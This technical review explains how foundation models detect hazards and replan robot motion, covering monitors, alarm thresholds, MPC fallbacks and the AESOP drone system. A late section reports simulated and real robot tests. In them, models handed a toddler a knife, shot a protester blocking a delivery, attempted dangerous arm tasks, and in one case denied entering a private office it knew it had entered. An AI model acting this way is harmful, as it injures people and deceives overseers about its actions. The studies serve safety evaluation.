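# How foundation models replan robot motion after a risk is detected

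## What happens between a detected risk and a safe motion

Replanning means changing a robot's intended motion while it is working. Robots replan constantly for ordinary reasons, such as a cart parked in a corridor or a gust of wind. Replanning is harder when something in the scene makes the task itself dangerous, and the robot must change its path, its controller or its task before the danger arrives. Since about 2022, researchers have used foundation models for this step. These are large models, pretrained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Some handle only language, some also take images, and some output robot actions. Their appeal is their general knowledge, since a model trained on much of the web can recognize that a burning roof is a bad place to land without an engineer programming that rule. Their main drawback, at least for a moving robot, is the time they take to answer.

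### A burning landing pad

A delivery drone's flight software tracks position, speed and nearby obstacles. By those measures, a final approach to a rooftop pad can be feasible even when the pad is on fire. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example. It simulates a package-carrying quadrotor that flies at about 2.5 m/s, with a parking lot and an open field marked in advance as places to divert to.

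The process starts with a runtime monitor, a component that watches the robot during operation. It compares the current scene with stored scenes from earlier successful flights. A burning roof resembles none of them, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm indicates only that the scene is unusual, not that it is dangerous. In a hardware test by the same group, an unfamiliar keyboard lying on the ground triggered it.

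Assessment comes next and is slower than detection. A language model receives a text description of the scene and a list of the available responses, and chooses one: carry on, divert to the parking lot, or divert to the field. While the model runs, the controller slows the drone and restricts it to motions from which it can still reach both sites, because the answer would be useless if it arrived after the drone had overshot the field.

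If the model's answer is the field, the controller still has to turn that label into speeds and thrusts that the motors can deliver before the drone can fly there and land. In the keyboard case, the model's answer was to carry on, and the drone resumed its original landing.

A drone that has diverted to a field still has a package to deliver. Engineers call the diversion a fallback, meaning the motion or mode a robot adopts when its normal plan can no longer be trusted. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for a fallback location, including waiting for the danger to pass, recalibrating sensors, working out a better plan and letting a person step in. The robot then either returns to its task or hands over control, and a system that plans only as far as the fallback location leaves that step to somebody else.

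### The loop that replanning interrupts

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors capture the surroundings, perception software turns the data into objects and places, a planner predicts possible futures and picks a course, and low-level controllers carry it out. Sinha and colleagues could run their cycle about ten times a second on the drone's onboard computer.

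According to the same review, an alarm matters even when nothing has gone wrong yet, because engineers argue that a system is safe only under the conditions they specified for it, called its operational design domain. The fire puts the drone outside that domain, so the argument no longer holds, even if the drone is flying steadily. Such a scene is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it is unlike the data that developers used to train or test the system.

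The deciding stage itself has layers that run at different speeds. In *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) separate high-level planning from the low-level models that generate movements and from the actuation that executes them. They note that a slow high-level model mainly delays decisions and replanning, rather than disrupting the inner control loop. The drone will therefore remain stable while it waits for an answer, but it may still fly into the smoke.

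A replanner replaces either a trajectory or a control policy, depending on how the robot produces its motion. A trajectory is a planned sequence of states over time, such as the robot's position and speed at each tenth of a second. Software can check the whole trajectory against a map before the robot moves. A control policy is a rule or learned model that maps what the robot senses to its next action, so it contains no future path to check. Predicting where a policy will take the robot requires simulating it forward from the current state, which produces a trajectory that is only as accurate as the simulation.

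The foundation models used in this loop differ in their inputs and outputs. A large language model (LLM) takes text and produces text. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (Khan, Waheed and Moon, 2025) points out that an LLM has no inherent grasp of metric quantities, sensor data or physical dynamics, so other software must describe the scene to it in words and turn its reply into motion. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images along with text and can produce text, a score for how well an image matches a phrase, or points in the image. Given a picture of a city block and the phrase "empty flat roof", for example, it can return a pixel on such a roof. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions directly, so the model itself is the control policy.

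### Geometric and semantic hazards

A geometric hazard, such as a wall or a second drone, endangers a quadrotor by being in its way, and a depth sensor with a distance threshold will usually detect it. A semantic hazard depends on what things are rather than where they are. For example, a landing pad that catches fire becomes dangerous even though its position and dimensions stay the same.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) takes its leading examples from Tesla's driving software, which had disengaged because of unlit traffic lights carried on a truck and had braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Every detection was arguably correct, but the software missed the context, such as the truck, that changed what the object meant. Conventional out-of-distribution detectors do poorly on these cases because each element is familiar.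 In the group's simulated driving tests, a detector that measures a vision model's confidence caught 30% of them.

Semantic hazards are also hard to list because things that are safe separately can be dangerous in combination. For a walking robot in a room under construction, Ganai and colleagues treat a ladder or a person alone as safe, but a person on a ladder as a risk of worker injury.

Motion software works with geometry, so a semantic judgment about a risk has to be converted into a region to avoid, a place to go or a speed limit, and some information is lost in the conversion. Ganai and colleagues draw a zone of fixed radius around the hazard, and they note that such a zone doesn't account for factors such as moving obstacles and wind.

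### Why the delay decides the design

Suppose a robot moves at speed v, takes a time t to react, and then brakes with constant deceleration a. The distance it covers before it stops is

d = v·t + v²/(2a).

The first term is the distance travelled before braking starts, and the second is the distance travelled while braking. For the drone at 2.5 m/s, braking at 3 m/s², the second term is only about one metre. For a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), it is 150 m with the same gentle braking, or 64 m at 7 m/s², roughly a hard stop on a dry road.

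| Delay before braking | Drone at 2.5 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | Car at 30 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | Car at 30 m/s, braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.3 m | 153 m | 67 m |
| 2 s | 6.0 m | 210 m | 124 m |
| 20 s | 51 m | 750 m | 664 m |

The distance travelled during the wait equals the braking distance when t = v/(2a), which is about 0.4 s for the drone and 2.1 s for the hard-braking car. With a longer wait, the robot travels farther before braking than during it. In the bottom row, more than doubling the car's braking force shortens the 750-metre stopping distance by only 86 metres.

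Measured delays range from hundredths of a second to many seconds. Sinha and colleagues timed their components on hardware meant for robots. Comparing a scene with past experience through a small embedding model, which turns text into a vector of numbers, took about 0.03 s. A remote query to GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted to reason step by step, took 3.1 s on average, and the same query to GPT-4 took 18.9 s, give or take about 4 s. These timings are from 2024, and newer models and faster hardware will change them. The gap between the quick check and the written-out reasoning is harder to remove, because a model that reasons in text has to generate its words one after another.

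A designer can let the quick check start slowing the robot, so that the first reaction doesn't wait for the slow model. The slow model can also run before any alarm. Ganai and colleagues query a VLM for landing spots during normal flight, which takes 5.8 s per query, and store the results. After an alarm, the drone only has to run a safety check, which takes about 0.01 s, and a path planner, which takes about 1.3 s. It travels a little over three metres in that time.

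The formula treats stopping as the goal, but stopping can itself cause an accident. In the simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, misread signs and lights made the car stop in the middle of intersections or on the freeway. A drone can hover almost anywhere for a few minutes, but a car in a fast lane usually has to move somewhere safe.

### MPC, recovery sets and safety filters

Most systems that pair a foundation model with a moving robot rely on older control methods. Model predictive control (MPC) optimizes a short future trajectory, executes only its first step, then optimizes again from wherever the robot has ended up. *RePLan* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of MPC that picks the actions u that minimize a summed cost Σ c(xₜ, uₜ) over a horizon of T steps, subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where x is the robot's state and f predicts the next one. The controller for the simulated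 quadrotor plans four seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. MPC suits replanning because a new cost or constraint takes effect on the next cycle.

A recovery set is a region of states in which the robot can remain safely once it has entered, such as standing in the field or hovering in a reserved zone. Requiring the planned trajectory to end in such a set ensures that the robot always has a fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) has the controller compute and store this fallback in advance. When the monitor triggers, the robot executes the stored sequence and provably reaches the recovery set within T + 1 steps, under the modeled disturbances and bounded perception errors. The proof assumes that the monitor has not missed a fault. It also covers only what is in the state x, so if x does not represent people, the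 recovery set could be a field full of them.

A safety filter sits between the planner and the motors and changes a proposed action as little as possible so that it meets safety constraints. The filter has to look ahead because, as Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) explain in *Human-AI Safety*, an action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state from which nothing can avert disaster. For example, a diving drone may not have hit anything yet but may be moving too fast to stop in time. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review filters that handle this with a backup policy, a known maneuver such as braking to a hover. Two of the designs simulate the normal policy for a short while and then the backup. If the combined path stays within the safe region and ends in a recovery set, the command goes through; otherwise the backup takes over. A third design instead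 adjusts the command using a control barrier function (CBF), which limits how fast a robot may approach danger. All of these designs can be overcautious, because they test whether the backup would be safe and may intervene when the normal policy would have been fine. A filter also enforces only the constraints it has, so it will let the drone land despite a fire unless something adds the fire to those constraints.

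### Where a model can intervene

The foundation model can change the drone's motion at several points, which differ mostly in how much the model has to produce.

The least demanding method is to have the model choose a prepared route. The model only outputs a label, and engineers can check every route beforehand, but if a fire has spread to both the parking lot and the field where the routes end, none of them is a right choice. A model that finds a new goal isn't limited to prepared routes. It can mark a roof that nobody had listed, and software converts the marked pixel into coordinates. However, the model may choose a bad goal. Ganai and colleagues found that their VLM sometimes marked spots next to people or cars, or spots too tight for a drone to enter easily.

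A model can also keep the goal and change the running controller's limits, for example by lowering the speed cap or requiring more distance from the smoke. If a learned policy such as a VLA drives the robot, there may be no explicit path or limit to edit, and the remaining option is to back up to an earlier state and run the policy again. Finally, the model can revise the task, such as by having the robot return to the depot or deliver next door. Revising the task covers the most situations and needs the most checking, since this particular robot must be able to carry out every new step.

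### From written contingencies to language-model replanning

For a long time, people wrote the responses to detected risks by hand, as rules such as "if the link drops, return home". These rules are quick and easy to test, but they cover only the situations their authors anticipated.

Language models were first used as planners that received no feedback from the robot. In SayCan, a 2022 system from Google, an LLM chose from a robot's existing skills without learning whether the last one had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added text to the model's prompt about whether the step had succeeded, which objects were in view, and what a person had said. Across 120 evaluations with a robot in an office kitchen, success rose from SayCan's 30.8% to 60.4%. When the experimenters deliberately disturbed the robot during drawer tasks, SayCan never succeeded, while the new system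 succeeded 44% of the time. However, people supplied the list of visible objects in the kitchen, and the model sometimes proposed handling objects that were not there, despite the feedback. Better planning also could not make up for poor grasping. Huang, Xia and colleagues left feedback about safety to future work.

In May 2023, Elhafsi and colleagues used an LLM to detect risks in driving scenes. The LLM read a list of the objects in a scene and judged whether anything in it might mislead the car. It flagged 92% of the anomalies, with false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations. With perfect scene descriptions, those figures became 100% and 8%, so much of the error came from the vision software. The vision software was not the only source of error, since reordering the objects in the prompt reversed the verdict in two of the mistaken cases. The monitor also had no direct information about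 what the car could do, and the study did not cover recovery, so the system could raise an alarm but not plan a motion in response.

*RePLan*, first posted in January 2024, connected diagnosis to motion. When a robot arm fails at a step, a VLM looks for the cause, such as a kettle in front of the microwave. An LLM then writes new steps and the reward functions that describe them, and MPC computes the movement. Skreta and colleagues measured 86% completion over eight simulated tasks with ten runs each, against 32.5% without replanning. But the arm has to fail before it replans, which is tolerable when a kettle is in the way but useless for a hazard such as a burning roof. The diagnosis could also be wrong when the VLM had found the cause. In one run, three of five VLM answers correctly identified the kettle, but the LLM that summarized them named the cabinet door. MPC also often generated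 movements that the researchers considered unsafe for a laboratory, so they had to add safety terms to its cost function.

The kitchen robot and the arm could stand still while a model generated its answer. Sinha and colleagues observed in 2024 that robotics work with foundation models had mostly relied on such pauses. They built their drone system, AESOP, to work without them by including the model's delay in the flight plan.

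## Detecting the risk and judging what it means

AESOP starts allowing for a slow model when the runtime monitor raises an alarm. What the robot can do next depends on the information in that alarm. Some monitors give the replanner a single number for how unusual the scene is. Others estimate the chance that the task will fail, or the time left before an accident. A vision-language model can describe the danger in a sentence.

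### What an alarm contains

A novelty score, such as the one from AESOP's embedding detector, doesn't show where the risk is, how soon the robot must respond, or what caused it. Hodge and colleagues illustrate how much the causes can differ with a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. The reader could encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside the car's operational design domain, or a European sign that is within the domain but so rare that the training set may have too few pictures of it. Faults in the robot itself, such as a camera that has started to blur, also produce unusual data.

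These causes call for different responses. A car among foreign signs should probably hand over control, while a car with a blurred camera should slow down and treat its images as unreliable, including any it sends to a VLM for an explanation. A novelty score alone doesn't identify the cause, so it supports only responses that make sense for all of them, mainly slowing down and asking a more capable model for an assessment. A low score doesn't prove that the situation is safe. The sign reader may not have learned to recognize a sign that was in its training data, and a detector that measures distance from that data would probably give the sign a low score.

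A failure probability is more about the robot's task than its surroundings. *SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025), a failure detector for VLAs, outputs a failure score so that the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help. A high score is a reason to interrupt the policy, but it doesn't show what is about to go wrong or which of those responses would work.

An estimate of the time to hazard lets the replanner check which responses it has time for. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a predictor for robot arms that outputs the probability of a hazard and the time until it occurs, scaled so that 0 means now and 1 means no hazard within the prediction horizon. Suppose a car at 30 m/s has three seconds left. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes 4.3 seconds, so the car has to steer as well as brake, and a 3.1-second language-model query would take too long. With ten seconds left, it has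 time for both the query and a full stop. The estimate doesn't include the hazard's direction, so the planner needs a separate map of the danger.

*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) describes a system that produces such a map from a camera image and the name of the object the robot is handling. The map assigns a risk value to every pixel. A VLM supplies a first estimate, and a second network, trained on videos of people doing things safely, adjusts it. The object's name matters because carrying coffee near a laptop is riskier than carrying a sponge near one. Software can project the risk values into three dimensions and add them to the cost that a trajectory optimizer minimizes, so the map can change the path directly.

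A VLM can convey the most information when it describes a risk in words. "A person is on the ladder ahead" identifies the hazard, suggests where it is, and gives a task planner a reason to postpone the delivery. But other software must translate the sentence for the controller, so designers often ask for a label or a rating instead, which is easier to act on but omits the explanation.

### Setting the threshold on normal data

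A numerical score triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold using data from normal operation, because they have many hours of it and few recorded accidents.

Suppose they collect n scores from normal operation and will accept a false-alarm rate of α. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th one as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

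and the brackets mean rounding up. Now a new normal score arrives. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, so that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely, then it has the same chance of landing at each of the n + 1 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is above k, and the probability of that is

(n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 scores and α = 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest score. Ten of the 200 possible ranks for a new score lie above it, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is exactly 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction, and they call the condition that all orderings are equally likely exchangeability.

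A stricter threshold needs more data, because the rank k can't be larger than n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. A 5% rate needs at least 19 scores, and a rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. Ten minutes of flight at 20 checks a second produces 12,000 scores, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer independent examples.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random numbers would meet it while missing almost every hazard, so engineers have to measure detection separately, on examples of real hazards. The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. If engineers calibrate a camera monitor by day and the robot works at night, the scores for normal operation may all rise, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

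### Why most alarms are false

Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5% per check, a monitor that checks 20 times a second raises 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a second on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of a second passing without a false alarm is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice, false alarms cluster because whatever confused the detector in one frame is usually still in view in the next.

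The rarity of hazards makes this worse. Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 10,000 checks and the monitor detects 90% of them. In a million checks, which take about 14 hours, there are 100 hazardous ones and the monitor flags 90. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

90/(90 + 49,995) ≈ 0.18%,

or about one in 560. A robot that diverted at every alarm would never deliver anything. Better detection barely helps, since catching all 100 hazards would raise the share only to 0.2%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 checks.

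One remedy is to require several alarms in a row, called a persistence check. Another is to add a second stage in which a slower, more capable model assesses the risk, as in AESOP. The table shows both applied to the monitor above. The second stage's 92% detection and 22% false-alarm rates are those Elhafsi and colleagues measured for their language-model monitor, and its 3.1-second response time is the average Sinha and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The calculations assume that all errors are independent and that a hazard lasts for at least three checks.

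| Rule for accepting an alarm | Hazards caught at the first attempt | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 1 s | 0.2% | none |
| Three checks in a row | 73% | 7 min | 37% | 0.1 s |
| One check, then a language model | 83% | 4.5 s | 0.7% | 3.1 s |
| Three checks in a row, then a language model | 67% | 30 min | 71% | 3.2 s |

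On these assumptions, the persistence check is worth its short delay. It takes a tenth of a second, in which a car at 30 m/s travels three metres. The same car travels more than 90 metres before the language model returns an answer, and the language model on its own still leaves the robot with a false alarm every few seconds. Alarms also arrive once a second and each answer takes three seconds, so the monitor would have to drop alarms or run several queries at once.

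But the independence assumption overstates how many false alarms persistence removes. If an odd shadow triggers the detector in one frame, it will probably trigger it in the next two as well. If all three checks always agree, the rule removes no false alarms and only adds delay. Persistence is good at removing brief glitches, such as a single corrupted frame. When a strange but harmless object stays in view, like the keyboard on the drone's landing site, the system needs to judge what the object is. The second stage may also do worse than the table suggests, because it receives scenes that were already difficult for a detector.

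The delay matters less if the robot slows down at the first alarm, as AESOP's drone does. But a false alarm every second would keep the robot slow all the time, so the first stage still needs a well-chosen threshold even with a second stage after it.

### SAFE: predicting failure from inside the policy

Novelty is a particularly poor predictor of failure for a robot that runs on a VLA, because developers build these models to attempt tasks they haven't seen. According to Gu and colleagues, VLAs succeed on as many as 80–90% of familiar tasks and on 30–60% of unfamiliar ones. A monitor that treated every unfamiliar task as a failure would interrupt many attempts that would have succeeded.

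SAFE instead uses the VLA's internal features. Each time the VLA chooses actions, its final layer computes a list of numbers, the feature vector, which the model decodes into movement. Gu and colleagues plotted these vectors for a VLA called π₀-FAST on a set of simulated household tasks. Vectors from failing runs gathered in one region of the plot, even when the tasks differed. In one run the robot dropped a pot, and at about that point its vectors moved into the failure region.

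The detector is a small network that converts these vectors into a failure score, and it comes in two versions. One scores each vector separately, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Here eₜ is the feature vector at time t, g is a two-layer network and σ maps its output to between 0 and 1. This score can never fall, so a bad stretch early in the run still counts later. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and its score can fall again if the run recovers.

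For training, Gu and colleagues labelled each complete run as a success or a failure, without marking when things went wrong. This makes the data easy to collect, but it also teaches the network to give high failure scores to the early steps of failed runs, when the robot may still have been doing fine. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per step. An alternative is to sample ten possible actions and measure how much they differ, but this made π₀ about 1.5 times slower and π₀-FAST 2.2 times slower.

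The calibration avoids the problem of one false alarm a second by controlling false alarms over a whole run. Gu and colleagues use successful runs to compute a threshold that varies with time, equal to the average score at each moment plus a margin. They choose the margins so that a new successful run should stay below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α. For a run of 200 independent checks, a 5% false-alarm rate over the whole run would require a rate of about 0.026% per check, roughly 200 times lower than the per-check rate in the worked example.

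Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the percent chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50 and a perfect detector gives 100. Across four simulated combinations of VLA and benchmark, the additive version of SAFE averaged 78 on tasks it had not been trained on, and the LSTM version averaged 77. The best competing method, which measured distances between the same internal features, averaged 74. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the features, and the trained network extracts somewhat more of it than measuring distances does. Methods based on how confident the VLA was in its output averaged between 54 and 62, not much better than guessing.

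In the LIBERO simulator, a run ends when the robot succeeds, while failed runs continue to the time limit. A detector that only counted elapsed time would therefore have scored perfectly. Gu and colleagues prevented this by cutting all runs of a task to the same length before comparing scores.

The results on a real robot arm were weaker. The team collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time for testing. SAFE's additive version was still the best method on the held-out tasks, but no method scored above 64. When plotted, the vectors from failed and successful runs overlapped. Gu and colleagues suspect that failures on the real tasks were too varied to produce similar vectors.

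In three of five test settings, SAFE raised more false alarms than the chosen rate, α, allowed. Its thresholds were calibrated on familiar tasks and applied to unfamiliar ones, which breaks the exchangeability condition that the false-alarm guarantee depends on. An engineer who sets α to 5% should therefore treat it as a target, not a guaranteed limit, when the robot's tasks are new.

The timing of detection also limits which responses are still possible. In simulation, SAFE could flag many failures early in the run, sometimes before human annotators judged that something had gone wrong. In the real-robot examples, the flag came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. After a slip, the robot can still retry if the object was a ball, but it is too late to keep a glass from falling.

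SAFE also predicts whether the robot will complete its task, which doesn't tell us whether the task is a good idea. By this measure, a robot succeeds if it carries a knife to a child without dropping it. Recognizing the danger requires judging what the scene means, and designers use general-purpose models for that.

### How well models judge danger in a scene

In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) tested whether these models can judge when a person is too close to a robot. They sorted 1,243 images from a mobile robot's camera into four danger levels. High meant a collision or discomfort was unavoidable without immediate action, moderate meant the robot should adjust its trajectory, low meant it should keep watching, and minimum meant there was no risk. Each level implies a response, so a replanner could act on the label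 directly.

Three open VLMs small enough to run on a robot (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and SmolVLM2, with 2 to 4 billion parameters) were tested on the images. Before any extra training, all three performed about as well as random guessing. They scored between 0.21 and 0.23 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 0.25 for the random baseline. Qwen recognized 40% of the high-danger images. InternVL and SmolVLM recognized under 3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they almost never chose that label.

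Fine-tuning on 200 images made little difference overall. The most sensitive combination, a fine-tuned Qwen with a prompt that led it through visual cues step by step, detected 79% of high-danger scenes, but its precision was very low, so most of its high-danger labels were wrong. High-danger scenes made up 18% of this dataset. On a robot that encounters them much less often, an even smaller share of the warnings would be correct.

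Rudas and Kuzmenko also asked each model to draw a box around the relevant person, and compared the boxes with the person's true position. The overlap was no better when the model's danger level was right (0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was wrong (0.22). A correct danger level was therefore no evidence that the model had found the right person, which is a problem for a replanner that needs the person's position to avoid them.

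These results come from small models, a small training set, and labels that people assigned by eye without measuring distances. They don't show what the largest models can do. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour got more encouraging results on a different question. They showed VLMs 100 images of objects or substances about to collide with a robot and asked them to rate the risk of damage from 0 to 10. The models could produce plausible ratings across eight categories of object. The ratings varied between models, so a threshold tuned for one may not suit another. This task may be easier because it relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that glass breaks, whereas judging whether someone is one metre away or three requires measuring the scene.

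Larger models have the general knowledge, but they don't always apply it when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios. Each model faced the same situations in a written hypothetical and in a simulation where it controlled a robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. In the simulation, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

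The gap matters when choosing a model to assess alarms. In a written test, the description already identifies the toddler and the knife, but a robot has to identify them from its camera. A model that judges the danger of knives well is of little use if it doesn't recognize that the robot is holding one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they caution that the rates don't reflect how often failures would happen in ordinary use. The comparison between text and simulation is the stronger result, and it suggests that text-only tests can substantially overestimate a model's safety in a robot.

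Better vision would not have prevented every failure in these tests. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) found failures of judgment in a simulated delivery robot that met an unexpected event on its way. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs and then continued with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The protester was plainly in the way and GPT-5.6 acted on that, so its error was in how it chose to respond.

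A test on real robot arms supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 the company Robocurve instructed models to carry out dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or a power bank into a pot of water. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 trials on four such tasks. On a fifth task, stabbing a baby doll, Fable refused all 20 times. That was the only task whose instruction named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test can't show which feature prompted the refusals. In the other four tasks, the danger came from combining ordinary objects, which is typical of semantic hazards. Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted across all five tasks, and a detector trained to predict task failure isn't designed to interrupt trials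 that succeed.

Fable's refusals also took a median of 23 seconds, which is harmless for an arm that hasn't started the task but too slow for a drone in flight.

### When one model both detects and replans

A model that can describe a hazard can usually propose a way around it, but if one model does both, a single mistake about the scene can make both steps fail. Suppose a household robot is carrying a knife toward a toddler, and its model mistakes the knife for a spatula. The model raises no alarm, because spatulas are harmless. If another component interrupts the robot anyway, the same model will probably suggest a new route to the toddler with the knife still in the gripper. Asking it to check that plan adds little protection, because the plan would be sensible for a spatula.

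Suppose a detector misses 8% of hazards, and a separate check on the plan also misses 8%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.64% of the time, or about once in 156 hazards. If both rely on the same misreading, they fail together up to 8% of the time, or about once in 12. Requiring the same result three times in a row doesn't help either, because the same model tends to repeat its mistake when given nearly the same image.

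Separate components can still share errors. SAFE is a different network from the VLA it monitors, but it takes the VLA's features as input, so it can't tell a knife from a spatula if those features don't distinguish them. SafeLoop's predictor is separate from the VLA but uses the same cameras, so a dirty lens affects both. Two VLMs from different companies may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar images. Engineers would have to measure how often two components fail on the same scenes before multiplying their error rates.

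The most independent checks use different information from the VLM. A depth sensor can stop a robot before it reaches a person the VLM has overlooked. Comparing the robot's recorded position with a floor plan that marks the private office would show whether the robot had gone in, whatever the model reported. But these checks are narrow. The depth sensor can't detect that the object in the gripper is a knife, and the floor plan covers only the rooms that somebody thought to mark.

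## Keeping several escape routes open while the model decides

AESOP pairs a fast model with a slow one. After an alarm, it plans several escape routes to the drone's landing sites at the same time and flies so that all the routes stay open until the language model responds.

### What goes wrong when the answer is late

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone whose planner did not account for the language model's delay. When the alarm went off, the planner had routes to two grassy fields. The model took 1.5 seconds to pick one. By then the drone had flown farther, and the planner had replaced the fields with a rooftop and a parking lot about five metres away. The drone still tried to reach the chosen field and crashed outside every landing zone.

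Driving models fail in a similar way. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo, a leading driving model, in a simulator and set a deadline for each output that was shorter than the model's latency. The car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. The harm from a delay depends on how the controller uses old outputs. If it repeats the last command, it ignores everything the car has sensed since, so errors build up. A controller can instead keep following the last planned path while correcting for the car's current position and speed, in which case errors come only from changes in the right path since the plan was made.

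More training can teach a model to extrapolate over the delay but can't remove it, so the model still acts on old observations. Huang, Wan and colleagues therefore time each candidate model on the vehicle's own computer, from camera frame to finished plan, before they look at its benchmark score. On a full-scale vehicle, this test ruled out the two highest-scoring models, and neither could complete a trip when the team tried them anyway.

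### The predecessor with one fallback

AESOP grew out of *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. At each step, that paper's controller optimizes a normal plan and a fallback plan together and requires both to start with the same input. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the robot has already taken the first step of its fallback and can follow the rest of the stored plan.

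In one simulation, a drone has to cross a busy road and may lose its camera-based position estimate at any moment. It must not land on the road, so the recovery sets are the ground on either side. The drone approaches with a fallback on the near side, slows down, and crosses only when it has found a fallback that reaches the far side. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, the drone had to crash-land on the road.

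The robot's plans need to share only one step if it starts its fallback immediately after an alarm, but a harmless keyboard on the ground can then abort a delivery. If a language model evaluates the alarm first, the robot must keep its fallback options available until the model responds.

### The fast detector and the slow chooser

Before deployment, AESOP's embedding model turns a text description of each normal scene into a vector eᵢ, which goes into a cache. In flight, an object detector lists what the camera sees, the same embedding model turns that list into a vector e, and the software computes

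s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e)/(‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A score of −1 means the cache contains a perfect match, and the score rises as the closest stored scene becomes less similar to the current one. Sinha and colleagues usually averaged over the five closest scenes rather than using only the closest, and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the normal scores. They calculated those normal scores by comparing each stored scene with all the others but not with itself, since it would have matched itself perfectly.

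In tests on written scenes for an air taxi, the detector classified 93% of scenes correctly using MPNet, a small embedding model with 110 million parameters. GPT-4 managed 86% with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without. The small model probably did better because its cache records what is normal for this particular aircraft, which GPT-4 had to infer. Accuracy depended most on how many kinds of normal object the cache covered. For example, a detector with few other normal scenes for comparison can miss the difference between a swarming flock of birds and a single flying bird.

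After an alarm, the slow model outputs a single number y, where 0 means "continue" and 1 to d select one of the d available interventions. On the air-taxi anomalies, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for an intervention in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. When it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first, those figures fell to 65% and 6%. The test scored only whether the model chose to intervene, so it doesn't show how often the model picked the best landing site.

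### The planning problem

At every time step, AESOP's controller plans one nominal trajectory, numbered 0, and one recovery trajectory for each intervention in a set Y of those currently on offer. Let xⁱ(k) be the predicted state of trajectory i after k steps, and uⁱ(k) the input at that step. The controller minimizes a cost C(x⁰, u⁰), such as the distance to the delivery point, subject to these constraints:

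| Constraint | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| xⁱ(k+1) = f(xⁱ(k), uⁱ(k)) | all trajectories | The motion follows the robot's dynamics f |
| xⁱ(k) ∈ X, uⁱ(k) ∈ U | all trajectories | The robot avoids known obstacles and respects its motor limits |
| xⁱ(0) = x | all trajectories | Every plan starts from the current state x |
| xⁱ(T+1) ∈ Rᵢ | recovery trajectories | Plan i ends in its own recovery set Rᵢ |
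| uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0) | recovery trajectories | They share their first input with the nominal plan |
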